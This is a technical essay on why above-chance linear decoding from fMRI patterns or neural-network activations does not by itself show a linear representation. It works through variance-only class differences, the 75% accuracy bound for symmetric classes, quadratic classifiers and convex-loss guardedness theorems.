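# What above-chance linear decoding does and does not show about linear and nonlinear representations

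## The inference from linear decoding to linear representation

Decoding, in neuroscience and machine learning, means predicting a variable from measurements of activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network. The variable might be the picture a person is looking at, or the truth of a sentence that a language model has just processed. Most decoding studies use a linear classifier, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and assigns a class according to whether the sum exceeds a threshold. When the classifier does better than guessing, it does not follow that the brain region or network represents the variable linearly, though researchers have often concluded this. In a linear representation, a change in the variable shifts activity proportionally along a fixed direction, but a linear classifier can also beat guessing on two classes whose average activity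 is exactly the same.

### Patterns, classifiers and chance

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through blood flow, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The values of a region's voxels on one trial form a pattern. A pattern across two voxels is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on graph paper. The same arithmetic applies to a pattern across 400 voxels, which is a point in a 400-dimensional space.

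Suppose that a person sees four pictures of cats and four of dogs, and that two voxels respond to the cats with the patterns (3, 1), (5, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 2), and to the dogs with (1, 3), (3, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 4). The average pattern, or class mean, is (4, 1) for cats and (2, 3) for dogs. The mean difference is the vector from the cat mean to the dog mean, (−2, 2). Variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, measures how widely the responses scatter. Here it is 0.5 in each voxel for both classes. A linear decoder that gives voxel 1 a weight of +1 and voxel 2 a weight of −1 assigns the cats scores of 2, 4, 4 and 2 and the dogs scores of −2, 0, 0 and −2, so a threshold of 1 sorts all eight correctly. If the patterns are plotted with one voxel on each axis, that threshold is a straight line, called the decision boundary.

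Classifying all eight trials correctly shows little, because the weights were chosen to fit those same trials. With many voxels and few trials, some set of weights will separate the trials under almost any labelling, including a random one. Researchers therefore test the rule on data that were not used to choose it. Suppose two new cat trials give (5, 2) and (2, 2), and two new dog trials give (1, 2) and (3, 4). The cat trials score 3 and 0, and the dog trials both score −1, so the rule gets the second cat trial wrong. Cross-validation repeats the fitting and testing with each part of the data left out in turn, usually one scanner run at a time in fMRI, and averages the results.

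Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportions correct in each class. The decoder classified half the new cats and all the new dogs correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 75%, where chance is 50%. A rule that always answers "cat" also gets 50%, however many cats there are, whereas its plain accuracy would be 90% on a test set of 90 cats and 10 dogs. Four test trials are far too few to distinguish 75% from luck, so a real study needs more trials and a statistical test.

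A linear probe applies the same procedure to a neural network, using the activations of one layer in place of voxels. Activations are the numbers that the layer's units compute for a given input. The researcher trains a linear classifier or linear regression on them without changing the network.

### Three claims that a decoding result may have to support

The weakest claim, the information claim, is that patterns and classes are statistically dependent, so the data carry information about the variable. Any decoder, linear or nonlinear, establishes this if it reliably beats chance on independent data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, recommend decoding for this purpose partly because it is conservative, since wrong assumptions about the data make the decoder perform worse on independent data.

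Information in this sense is easy to find. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, describe a 2006 competition to predict people's ratings of film segments from their fMRI data. Many of the voxels that the winning team's classifier used were in places such as the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, and may well have reflected head motion and other bodily noise. This information was useful for predicting the ratings but revealed little about how a brain represents a film.

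The readout claim is that a downstream unit, such as a neuron in the next brain area, could obtain the variable by taking a weighted sum of the activity. To support this claim, the decoder has to be linear and has to work on new examples as well as new trials. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a decoder trained on one image of a cat and one of a dog should succeed even on activity from the retina, where the patterns for the two categories are heavily entangled. Only a test on different cats and dogs can show whether the decoder distinguishes the categories rather than the two images. The claim also requires some reason to think that a real unit receives enough of the measured activity.

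The linear-representation claim is about how activity patterns are arranged. The modest version is that the class means differ, and the full version is that activity moves along one direction in proportion to the variable's value. Testing the modest version requires estimating the difference between the means and checking it on independent data. Testing the full version requires more than two values of the variable, because any two distinct means define a direction but don't determine where activity for an intermediate value would fall. Classification accuracy estimates neither the difference between the means nor how activity changes with the variable's value.

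### How accuracy came to stand for a linear code

The inference from information to linear representation goes back to the study that made linear decoding popular in brain imaging. In *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, Kamitani and Tong (2005) showed four people striped gratings at eight orientations, in 16-second blocks, with 20 to 24 blocks per orientation. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, prefer particular orientations. But a voxel there holds about 40,000 neurons (*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*), and researchers had assumed that their preferences would average out. Kamitani and Tong guessed that each voxel keeps a weak bias, because its neurons or blood vessels are unevenly distributed, and that the biases of many voxels together reveal the orientation.

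They trained eight linear detectors, one per orientation, on 400 voxels from V1 and its neighbour V2, and predicted the orientation whose detector had the largest output. The root mean square error ranged from 17.9 to 31.2 degrees across the four people, compared with about 53 degrees for guessing. For two of them, a decoder trained on one day still worked on data recorded more than a month later.

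Kamitani and Tong also ran a control that relied on the decoder being linear. They gave the same kind of detector the raw pixels of small black-and-white gratings whose stripes shifted position at random. It performed poorly because, they explained, orientation is a higher-order property that no weighted sum of pixels can express. When the pixels first passed through nonlinear orientation filters, similar to V1 neurons, the detectors succeeded. So the weighted sum could not have created the selectivity, and the orientation information had to be "inherent in individual voxels".

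By 2006 this reasoning had become general advice. In an influential review, *Beyond mind-reading*, Norman, Polyn and colleagues wrote that a linear classifier adds up the evidence from each voxel separately, so it will beat chance only if some voxels are individually sensitive to the variable. They saw no such guarantee for nonlinear classifiers. A multi-layer network can learn to recognise the emotion in a photographed face even though no single pixel is informative, but the classifier has then made the emotion explicit, not the input. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) made the same point about the retina in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*. A powerful enough nonlinear classifier could tell faces from houses using retinal activity, but it would be a serious mistake to infer that the retina represents those categories explicitly. They wrote that linear classifiers avoid this kind of error.

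The advice was sound as a warning against nonlinear classifiers, but it also introduced, mostly without argument, the belief that a linear classifier's weighted sum can respond only to differences in the class means. Anyone who holds that belief can conclude from above-chance linear decoding that the means differ, without noticing the assumption.

### The case for "explicit" information

Kriegeskorte and Douglas give a careful version of the positive argument for treating linear decodability as a fact about the code. A decoder succeeds only if the information is in a format that it can exploit. Linear decoders need the two distributions of patterns to be linearly separable "to some extent", so they will miss information in a more complicated format. Kriegeskorte and Douglas count this as both a weakness and a strength, because the simpler the decoder, the more its success reveals about the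 format. They prefer decoders that a single neuron could implement. If such a decoder succeeds, a neuron that receives input from enough of the pattern could read out the variable directly. Information of this kind is sometimes called "explicit".

This is a good argument for the readout claim, and it does not depend on class means. A neuron that fires when a weighted sum passes a threshold will do better than chance wherever the linear classifier with the same weights and threshold does, whatever feature of the patterns makes the classifier work. Readout by a single neuron also does not have to be linear. Kriegeskorte and Douglas include radial basis functions among the operations that neurons can implement. A radial basis function unit responds according to how close a pattern is to a preferred pattern, so it could distinguish a tightly clustered class from a widely scattered one with the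 same mean.

Showing that two classes are linearly separable in the neural code would require linear decoding accuracy so high that measurement noise could account for the remaining errors. In practice, accuracy is often well above chance but far from perfect, so the data leave open whether the classes are linearly separable.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit, quoted in Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein's *Decoding the Brain* (2017), define a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of the neurons' activities can read it out. Ritchie and colleagues dispute even the readout claim for typical brain-imaging data. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because the classifiers find whatever distinguishes the conditions, including things the brain may have no way of using. One fMRI study they cite decoded the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from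 V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. The blood-vessel explanation of orientation decoding raises the same worry. If a voxel's bias comes from the layout of its vessels, no neuron could apply the weights that suit the voxels, since neurons receive signals from other neurons and not from voxels.

That criticism is about whether a brain uses, or could use, the information the decoder extracts. Answering it completely, for instance by recording every neuron that feeds the downstream unit, would still leave the linear-representation claim unsupported.

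### The objection

*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) describes a mistaken argument that linear classifiers are sensitive to linear differences, that linear differences are differences in class means, and that a linear classifier must therefore be at chance when the means are equal. Görgen and colleagues encountered the problem in a button-press experiment where the analysis itself had made one class of patterns more variable than the other. The argument fails because a straight boundary that does not pass through the common mean cuts off a larger share of the more variable class than of the less variable one, which allows above-chance classification. This is true even of classifiers that use the class means, such as linear discriminant analysis and the rule that assigns each pattern to the nearer mean.

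Görgen and colleagues conclude that successful linear classification permits no direct inference about whether a representation is linear or nonlinear. They list Kamitani and Tong, Norman and colleagues, and Naselaris and colleagues as examples of work that draws this inference, along with more recent papers such as *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017). They note that if one class really is more variable than the other, the classifier has detected a true difference and the claim that information is present still holds, but it is a mistake to call that difference a difference in means.

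Kamitani and Tong's pixel control shows how easy the premise is to overlook. In a vertical grating, a column of 20 pixels lies within one stripe, so if the stripes shift at random, the column is all white in half of the images and all black in the other half. In a horizontal grating, the column crosses every stripe, and about half its pixels are white. The average number of white pixels is about 10 for both orientations. Yet the rule "vertical if more than 15 are white", which is a weighted sum with a threshold, classifies half the vertical gratings and all the horizontal ones correctly, a balanced accuracy of 75%. The rule is also a counterexample to the guarantee of Norman and colleagues, because each pixel is white about half the time in both orientations, so no single pixel favours either one. Training the detectors evidently did not produce such a rule, but that does not prove that none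 existed.

Kamitani and Tong's conclusion about V1 has better support than the general rule that others drew from it, because of a second result in the same paper. They plotted the average output of their detectors against orientation and found smooth curves, each centred on the orientation that the detector was trained to detect. A detector's output is a weighted sum **w**·**x**, where **w** is the vector of weights and **x** is a pattern. The mean of **w**·**x** is **w** times the mean of **x**, so a detector's average output can differ between two orientations only if the mean patterns differ. For data outside the training set, the curves are therefore direct evidence that the mean patterns differ, which the accuracy figures alone would not have provided.

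### The same inference with linear probes

Research on artificial networks has its own version of the linear-representation claim, called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, attribute the term's popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which held that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The survey counts two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

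Some of the early evidence came from probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues remark that one might naively have taken the first result as evidence of a nonlinear representation. By the standard of above-chance decoding, the same 62–75% would count as evidence of a linear one. Because a middling accuracy can be taken as evidence for either conclusion, neither should rest on it. A large mean difference, however, is by far the most likely explanation for the 99% accuracy.

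The inference is plainest in work that treats the hypothesis as a statistical one. According to the survey, Reizinger and colleagues tested whether linear decoders could predict human-labelled attributes of photographs, such as an object's size or position, significantly above chance from the second-to-last layer of two image-recognition networks. A positive result shows that a weighted sum of the layer's activations can partly recover the attribute, but it does not show whether the attribute shifts the average activation or only its spread.

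Lee and colleagues want the hypothesis to be falsifiable, and they separate two things that the literature runs together: the formation of a representation, which probes address, and its use by the rest of the network, which takes an intervention on the activations to establish. For formation they propose a definition. A feature is linearly represented at a given layer, over a given set of inputs, if there are weights W and a constant b for which

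E[ loss( W·emb(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε,

where emb(x) is the layer's activation for input x, y(x) is the true value of the feature, E is the average over inputs, and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. If the loss simply counts errors, the left-hand side is one minus the probe's accuracy. With ε at 0.4, a probe that is right 60% of the time qualifies, and two equally common classes that differ only in variance can pass. With ε at zero they cannot: if every member of one class scores above the threshold and every member of the other below it, the average scores differ, and so must the class means. Any tolerance above zero gives up that guarantee, because a few extreme patterns can pull one class's mean back onto the other's while the probe goes on sorting nearly everything correctly.

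## How a straight boundary separates classes with the same mean

The simplest case has one voxel, whose responses to classes A and B are both normally distributed with mean 0. The standard deviation is sA for class A and sB for class B, and sB is larger. A linear classifier can only compare this single response with a threshold, c. Suppose it labels responses below c as A and all others as B. For now c is a fixed number, and how training might choose it is a separate question.

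### Accuracy at a fixed threshold

The share of a normal distribution below a given point depends only on how many standard deviations the point lies from the mean. Let Φ(z) stand for the share that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean, so that Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. The threshold lies c/sA standard deviations from the mean of class A, and the rule is right about the members of A below it, a share of Φ(c/sA). It is right about the members of B above the threshold, a share of 1 − Φ(c/sB). Balanced accuracy is the average of these two shares:

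balanced accuracy = ½ [Φ(c/sA) + 1 − Φ(c/sB)] = ½ + ½ [Φ(c/sA) − Φ(c/sB)].

For any positive threshold c, c/sA is larger than c/sB because sB is the larger standard deviation. Φ is an increasing function, so the last bracket is positive and the rule beats chance. A negative threshold of the same size puts the rule below chance by the same amount, and swapping the two labels then puts it above chance. Accuracy is 50% only when the threshold is at the common mean or infinitely far from it. Görgen and colleagues show this by plotting expected accuracy against the position of the boundary.

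Suppose class B is much wider than class A. A threshold just beyond the edge of A has nearly all of A on its correct side. Relative to B's width, that threshold is still close to the centre, so slightly under half of B lies beyond it. The rule therefore classifies nearly 100% of A and nearly 50% of B correctly, and the average is well above 50%. When B is only moderately wider, the rule misclassifies more of B, but its accuracy on A is always further above 50% than its accuracy on B is below 50%.

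### The best threshold

Moving the threshold a little to the right gains the members of A that it passes and loses the members of B that it passes. The move pays as long as A is the denser class at that point, so the best threshold is where the two bell curves cross. The height of a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s is proportional to (1/s)·exp(−c²/2s²), which gives the condition

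(1/sA)·exp(−c²/2sA²) = (1/sB)·exp(−c²/2sB²).

Taking logarithms and collecting the terms in c² gives

ln(sB/sA) = (c²/2)·(1/sA² − 1/sB²),

and therefore

c² = 2·sA²·sB²·ln(sB/sA) / (sB² − sA²).

The equation has a positive and a negative solution. *Linear classifier design under heteroscedasticity in Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2017) addresses the same ambiguity for the general case of two normal classes with different covariances, using the second derivative of the error to identify the minimum. For the rule "below c is A", the positive solution is the best threshold and the negative one is the worst. With the labels swapped, the negative solution is as good as the positive one was, so there are two equally good boundaries, one on each side of the narrow class. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* gives a more general formula that allows for different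 means and unequal class frequencies. It reduces to the one above when the means are equal and the classes are equally common.

Suppose sA = 1 and sB = 2. This ratio results from averaging 12 trials for one class and 3 for the other when each trial has the same independent noise, as in the button-press experiment of Görgen and colleagues. The formula gives c² = 2·1·4·ln 2 / 3 ≈ 1.85, so c ≈ 1.36, which is 1.36 standard deviations from the mean of A and 0.68 from the mean of B. Since Φ(1.36) ≈ 0.913 and Φ(0.68) ≈ 0.752, the rule classifies 91.3% of A and 24.8% of B correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 58.1%. Balanced accuracy changes little with the threshold, and is 57.5% at c = 1 and 56.8% at c = 2.

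Only the ratio of the standard deviations affects the best accuracy, since multiplying every response by a constant changes nothing but the units. The formula gives these values for other ratios:

| sB/sA | Best threshold, in units of sA | A correct | B correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 85.3% | 17.0% | 51.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.21 | 88.7% | 21.0% | 54.8% |
| 2 | 1.36 | 91.3% | 24.8% | 58.1% |
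| 3 | 1.57 | 94.2% | 30.0% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 1.83 | 96.6% | 35.7% | 66.2% |
| 10 | 2.16 | 98.4% | 41.5% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 3.04 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 74.3% |

A 10% difference in standard deviation, as in the top row, would be enough to give a linear probe an accuracy of 51.2%. With 100,000 test examples, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, so that accuracy would be more than seven standard errors above chance.

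A difference in means can also produce an accuracy in this range. If A and B had the same standard deviation but different means, the best threshold would lie halfway between the means, and balanced accuracy would be Φ(d/2), where d is the difference between the means in standard deviations. Balanced accuracy is 58.1% when d ≈ 0.41. A researcher who sees only the 58.1% therefore can't tell whether one class has twice the standard deviation of the other or whether the means differ by about 0.41 standard deviations.

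### Why accuracy stops at 75%

The accuracies in the table approach 75% but do not reach it. This limit holds for any two classes that are symmetric about the same point, whether or not their responses follow a bell curve. Symmetric here means that, within each class, a response at any distance above the point is as likely as one the same distance below it.

To see why, put the common centre at 0 and use the same rule, with A below the threshold c and B above. If c is positive, at most half of B lies above it, because by symmetry at most half of B lies above 0. Even if the rule gets every member of A right, balanced accuracy can't exceed (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%. If c is zero or negative, at most half of A lies below it, so the limit is again 75%. The same argument holds if the labels are swapped.

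The proof also works for any number of voxels. If both classes of patterns are symmetric about the same point **m**, then within each class **m** + **v** is as likely as **m** − **v** for every vector **v**. A weighted sum with weights **w** gives these two patterns scores at equal distances on either side of **w**·**m**. The scores of both classes are therefore symmetric about **w**·**m**, so the one-dimensional proof applies and no choice of weights and threshold can do better than 75%.

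Some classes reach the 75% limit, as the vertical and horizontal gratings did when a rule counted the white pixels in a column. An accuracy reliably above 75% means that the two classes are not both symmetric about the same point. It does not quite prove that their means differ, because skewed classes can share a mean and still exceed the limit.

The belief that equal means leave a linear classifier at chance has persisted, and it appears as a theorem in recent work on language models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train linear probes on the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which are the vectors a model assigns to the numbers before processing them. The probes are trained to recover a number's remainder when divided by T, so with T = 2 they must distinguish odd numbers from even ones. The first part of the theorem states that no linear probe can beat chance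 if the average embedding is the same for every remainder. The proof infers this directly from the equality of the means.

Four numbers are enough for a counterexample. Let the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 be 0, −1, 0 and +1. The even and odd numbers then both have a mean embedding of 0. The rule "even if the embedding is below ½" classifies 0, 2 and 3 correctly and 1 incorrectly, for 75% accuracy. Repeating the four values for the numbers up to 999 gives the same result. A particular training procedure might fail to find this rule, but the theorem is about every linear probe.

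The mistake doesn't affect the main finding of Fu and colleagues, which concerns the opposite error. They show that the Fourier power of a periodic pattern in the embeddings measures how far apart the class means are. An LSTM, an older type of network, had more of this power at period 10 than a Transformer trained on the same text, yet linear probes of the LSTM remained at chance because the variation within each class was much larger than the differences between the means. A difference in variance is also not a plausible explanation for their successful probes. For odd against even numbers, the Transformer's probe scored 96 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For two equally common classes, this means an accuracy of 98%, far above the 75% limit.

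### From one voxel to several

With several voxels, the threshold applies to the weighted sum. If the patterns are normally distributed, so are the weighted sums, and everything above applies to them. The variance of the weighted sum is **w**ᵀΣ**w**, where **w** is the vector of weights and Σ is the class's covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each voxel and the covariance of each pair. When the classes have equal means, the best accuracy for a given **w** depends only on the ratio of the two classes' standard deviations along **w**, so the best linear classifier uses the direction in which this ratio is furthest from 1.

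Hebart and Baker use three two-voxel examples to show how this case departs from the usual reading of a decoding result. In each, they build the data from signal (the difference between the class means) and noise, then ask whether the classifier's weights reflect the signal and whether its accuracy reflects the signal-to-noise ratio.

In Example 1, both voxels carry signal and their noise is uncorrelated. If the class means differ by 1 in voxel 1 and by 2 in voxel 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both, the best weights are proportional to those differences, in the ratio 1 to 2. Accuracy is then 86.8%, and it rises with the signal-to-noise ratio.

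In Example 2, the class means differ only in voxel 2, but the noise in the two voxels is negatively correlated, so when one voxel's response goes up, the other's tends to go down. Suppose the means differ by 1, the noise in each voxel has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation is −0.5. The best classifier gives voxel 1 half the weight of voxel 2, although voxel 1 carries no signal, because adding part of its response cancels some of the noise in voxel 2. Accuracy rises from 69.1% with voxel 2 alone to 71.8% with both. The weights no longer show where the signal is, but accuracy still measures how large the mean difference is relative to the noise.

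In Example 3, the two conditions have the same mean pattern and the same variance in voxel 1, but one condition varies more than the other in voxel 2. The standard deviation in voxel 1 is 1 for both conditions, and in voxel 2 it is 1 for one condition and 2 for the other. Equal weights produce sums with standard deviations of 1.41 and 2.24, a ratio of 1.58, and the best accuracy is 55.4%. Putting all the weight on voxel 2 restores the ratio to 2 and the best accuracy to 58.1%, as in the one-voxel case. Someone who read the weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that voxel 2 responds more strongly to one of the conditions, when its mean response is the same for both and only the variability differs.

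Hebart and Baker say that in Example 3 one condition is always classified correctly and the other is "only sometimes misclassified". This overstates how well the classifier can do. With symmetric noise and a common mean, a linear classifier that gets more than half of one condition right must get at least half of the other wrong. Hebart's teaching slides, *Design of MVPA Studies*, show a scatter plot in which a classifier is 48% correct when the two conditions are equally variable and 70% correct when they are not. With normally distributed patterns and unlimited data, reaching 70% would require a standard deviation about ten times larger in one condition than in the other, so chance variation in the plotted sample may have contributed to the 70%.

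Hebart and Baker also write that the effect extends beyond accuracy to d-prime and the area under the ROC curve. They are right about d-prime, which compares the rate of correct "A" answers with the rate of false ones after converting both to standard deviations. At the best threshold in the worked case, d-prime is 1.36 − 0.68 = 0.68, whereas a useless classifier would score 0. The ROC area is different because it does not involve a threshold. It is the probability that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other. If both sets of scores are symmetric about the same point, the difference between a score from one class and a score from the other is as likely to be positive as negative, so the area is exactly 0.5 for any fixed set of weights. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* includes a proof that, for two normal distributions,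 the area exceeds 0.5 only if the means differ.

A figure in Nili, Walther and colleagues (2020), *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations*, shows the same situation with two round clouds of patterns, a small one for condition A inside a large one for condition B. According to its caption, which the journal omitted from the article and published in a *Correction* (2021), a linear decoder may maximise its accuracy by placing the boundary to one side of the small cloud. It then classifies all of A and some, but less than half, of B correctly, so its average accuracy is above 50%.

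The formula agrees with this description except for the 100% figure. With normal distributions and a ratio of 2, the boundary that maximises accuracy cuts through the edge of the small cloud and misclassifies 8.7% of A. Moving the boundary to three of A's standard deviations from the shared mean would classify nearly all of those patterns correctly, but only 6.7% of B would remain beyond it, and balanced accuracy would fall to 53.3%.

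Nili and colleagues add that the problem also arises when the clouds are not round, and that spatial whitening does not solve it. Whitening transforms the voxels so that their noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance. Because this transformation is linear and reversible, the classifier has the same set of boundaries to choose from, and the best of them is as accurate as before. Nili and colleagues accept that the brain might exploit a variance difference, but they find it harder to interpret than a mean difference and recommend cross-validated distances, which are not affected by it.

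### What a quadratic classifier gains

A single threshold poorly separates two classes that share a mean. In the worked case, A is denser between −1.36 and +1.36, and B is denser outside that interval. The linear rule's threshold is at one end of the interval, so the rule misclassifies every member of B beyond the other end.

A quadratic classifier, which can also use squares and products of the measurements, does not have this problem. It can assign a response to A if x² is less than c², which puts a boundary at each end. The rule is right about the share of A inside the interval, 2Φ(c/sA) − 1, and about the share of B outside it, 2 − 2Φ(c/sB). The average is

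balanced accuracy = ½ + Φ(c/sA) − Φ(c/sB),

and its margin above chance is exactly twice that of the linear rule. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the quadratic rule gets 82.6% of A and 49.7% of B right, for a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 58.1% for the linear rule. At a ratio of 10 the figures are 89.9% and 70.0%. No classifier of any kind can do better on these data, since the quadratic rule always picks the class that is denser at the observed response.

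The gap widens quickly as voxels are added. If 100 voxels have independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 for class A and 2 for class B, then each squared response averages 1 for A and 4 for B. The squared length of a pattern, which is the sum of its 100 squared responses, therefore averages 100 for A and 400 for B. Its standard deviation is about 14 for A and 57 for B, so the two classes hardly overlap. A pattern is equally likely under both classes when its squared length is 100 times the earlier c², or about 185. A quadratic classifier with this cut-off makes about one error in a million. With the corresponding cut-offs for fewer voxels, its accuracy is 93.4% for 10 voxels and 73.6% for 2.

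The best linear classifier is no more accurate with 100 voxels than with one. The sum of all 100 responses has a standard deviation of 10 for A and 20 for B, the same ratio of 2 as in a single voxel. Any other weights also give a ratio of 2, so the accuracy stays at 58.1%. Squared responses are never negative, so they add up across voxels, whereas positive and negative responses largely cancel in a weighted sum.

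Mean differences behave in the opposite way. If the classes had equal variances and their means differed by 0.41 standard deviations in each of the 100 voxels, a linear classifier would again get 58.1% from any one voxel. But the sum of the 100 responses would have class means 41 apart and a standard deviation of 10, so a linear classifier would get about 98% from the sum.

These figures depend on the noise being independent across voxels, which is rare for neighbouring voxels. The more noise the voxels share, the less each additional voxel improves accuracy. If all 100 voxels moved together perfectly, they would carry no more information than one, and the quadratic classifier's accuracy would fall back to 66.1%.

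## What training finds when the class means are equal

In the worked case, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best possible threshold achieves 58.1%. In practice, a training algorithm sets the weights and the threshold by minimising the average loss over the training patterns, where the loss measures how bad each prediction is. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that if every class has the same mean, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, which gives every pattern the same score. This theorem seems to rule out any success with equal means. They use it to build a method that, according to their abstract, "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept".

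The theorem is correct, but it applies only to convex losses, and counting errors is not a convex loss.

### Why the theorem does not cover accuracy

A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The average loss of several scores is then at least the loss of their average score, which is Jensen's inequality. For example, with a squared loss and a target of 0, scores of 0 and 2 have losses of 0 and 4, which average 2, while the average score of 1 has a loss of 1.

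The proof applies Jensen's inequality to each class separately. A linear predictor gives the pattern **x** a score of **w**·**x** + b, so its average score over a class with mean **m** is **w**·**m** + b. If classes A and B have the same mean, they have the same average score, k. The inequality then implies that the average loss over A is at least the loss from giving a member of A the score k, and the same holds for B. The predictor's overall loss is therefore at least that of a constant predictor that gives every pattern the score k, so the best constant predictor does at least as well as any linear predictor.

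Belrose and colleagues say that data "linearly guard" a label if no linear predictor beats the best constant on any convex loss. They also prove a converse for the log loss (cross-entropy), which logistic regression minimises: if no linear predictor beats the best constant on this loss, the class means are equal. This is because the slope of the average log loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the class means, so if the means differ, a small step along that difference lowers the loss.

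By the theorem, if a linear probe's log loss on new data is reliably below that of the best constant prediction, the class means differ, whatever the probe's accuracy. A log loss above the constant's does not show whether the means differ, because an overfitted probe can have one even when they do.

The proof does not apply to accuracy, because an error counts as one error however far the score is on the wrong side. In the worked case, let the score be the response minus 1.36, with negative scores going to A. Both classes then have an average score of −1.36. A constant predictor with that score gets all of A right and all of B wrong, for an error rate of 50%. If counting errors were a convex loss, no linear rule could do better. The inequality holds for class A, where the rule misclassifies 8.7% and the constant misclassifies none, but it fails for class B, where the rule misclassifies 75.2%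 and the constant 100%. The rule's average error rate is therefore 41.9%.

A convex loss can be lower for a constant prediction than for a classifier that gets three of four answers right. This happens with the four embeddings that refuted the theorem of Fu and colleagues (0 and 0 for the even numbers, −1 and +1 for the odd ones). If the score for "even" is ½ minus the embedding, the three correct answers have a log loss of 0.47 each, but the error at −1 has a loss of 1.70. The average is 0.78, worse than the 0.69 from always giving both classes a probability of ½. No rescaling of the score brings the average below 0.69.

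Belrose and colleagues also list "statistical parity" of every linear classifier among the conditions equivalent to equal means. In fairness research, this usually means that a classifier makes each decision equally often in each group. Belrose and colleagues instead prove that the average score, before any threshold, is the same in each group. In the worked case the average scores are identical, yet the rule assigns 91.3% of A and 75.2% of B to class A.

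Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, separate log loss from accuracy. They imagine a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability barely above ½, so its accuracy is perfect although its log loss is almost that of a constant. The data in this example are not guarded, because multiplying the classifier's weights by a large number would push those probabilities towards 1 and the loss towards zero. The worked case, in which two classes differ only in variance, is a better example because it satisfies the log-loss definition exactly and still allows 58.1% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues add a second definition based on accuracy, under which the best linear classifier may exceed the best constant by no more than a chosen tolerance. The worked case fails this definition for any tolerance below about 8 percentage points.

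The gap between convex loss and accuracy can be far larger than 8 points. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, construct a one-dimensional case in which most of the positive class, say 90%, lies at a small positive value M and the rest at −1. The negative class is the mirror image. A threshold at 0 is 90% accurate for any M. But as M approaches zero, minimising any of the usual convex losses produces the opposite labelling, which is 90% wrong, because the few distant patterns dominate the loss. At M = 1/9 both class means are exactly 0, so no linear predictor beats a constant on a convex loss, although the threshold at 0 is still 90% accurate. (The 75% limit does not apply, because these classes are not symmetric.)

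Minimising a common loss such as the log loss over all possible rules also minimises errors, a guarantee known as classification calibration. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this guarantee is relevant only if the rules searched include the best one. When the classes differ only in variance, the best rule is quadratic, so a linear classifier cannot express it.

With unlimited data and equal means, logistic regression sets all its weights to zero and gives every pattern the same probability, so its accuracy is 50%. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that its ROC area is also 0.5, though other linear scores can still be informative. In the example with M = 1/9, the raw value has an ROC area of 0.81. He, Li and colleagues also note that equal means in the data used for fitting do not guarantee equal means in new data. The same gap between a sample and its population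 allows a variance difference to affect the classifier.

### Boundaries from a finite sample

A nearest-centroid classifier estimates each class's mean from the training patterns and assigns a new pattern to the class with the nearer estimate, so its boundary is midway between the two estimates. In the one-voxel case with n training patterns per class, the estimated mean has a standard error of 1/√n for A and 2/√n for B. Although the true means are equal, the estimates almost always differ, so training almost always produces a boundary, and that boundary is almost never exactly at the shared true mean.

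By the fixed-threshold formula, the rule beats chance if the true centre is on the side of A, the narrow class, and drops below chance by the same margin if it is on B's side. The centre is on A's side whenever A's estimate is closer to it than B's, which is the more likely outcome because B's estimate is noisier.

The probability has a simple form. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables lies between −r and r with probability (2/π)·arctan r. A's estimate divided by B's is half such a ratio, so the probability that A's estimate is closer to the centre is

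(2/π)·arctan 2 ≈ 0.705.

The number of training patterns cancels out, so for any n about 70% of training sets give a rule that is better than chance and about 30% give one that is worse. A single fold of a cross-validation can therefore score below chance while the average over many datasets is above it. The average is raised further because boundaries far from the centre, which affect accuracy most, usually result from a large error in B's estimate. When the boundary is two of its own standard deviations from the centre, the centre is on A's side 93% of the time.

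Görgen and colleagues simulated this case 100,000 times. Each dataset had ten numbers from each class, and cross-validation left out one pair at a time. The nearest-centroid classifier averaged 51% correct overall, 56% for the narrow class and 47% for the wide one. An exact calculation for nine training numbers per class gives 51.6% overall, 56.7% for the narrow class and 46.5% for the wide one. With 100 training numbers per class, overall accuracy would be 50.5%.

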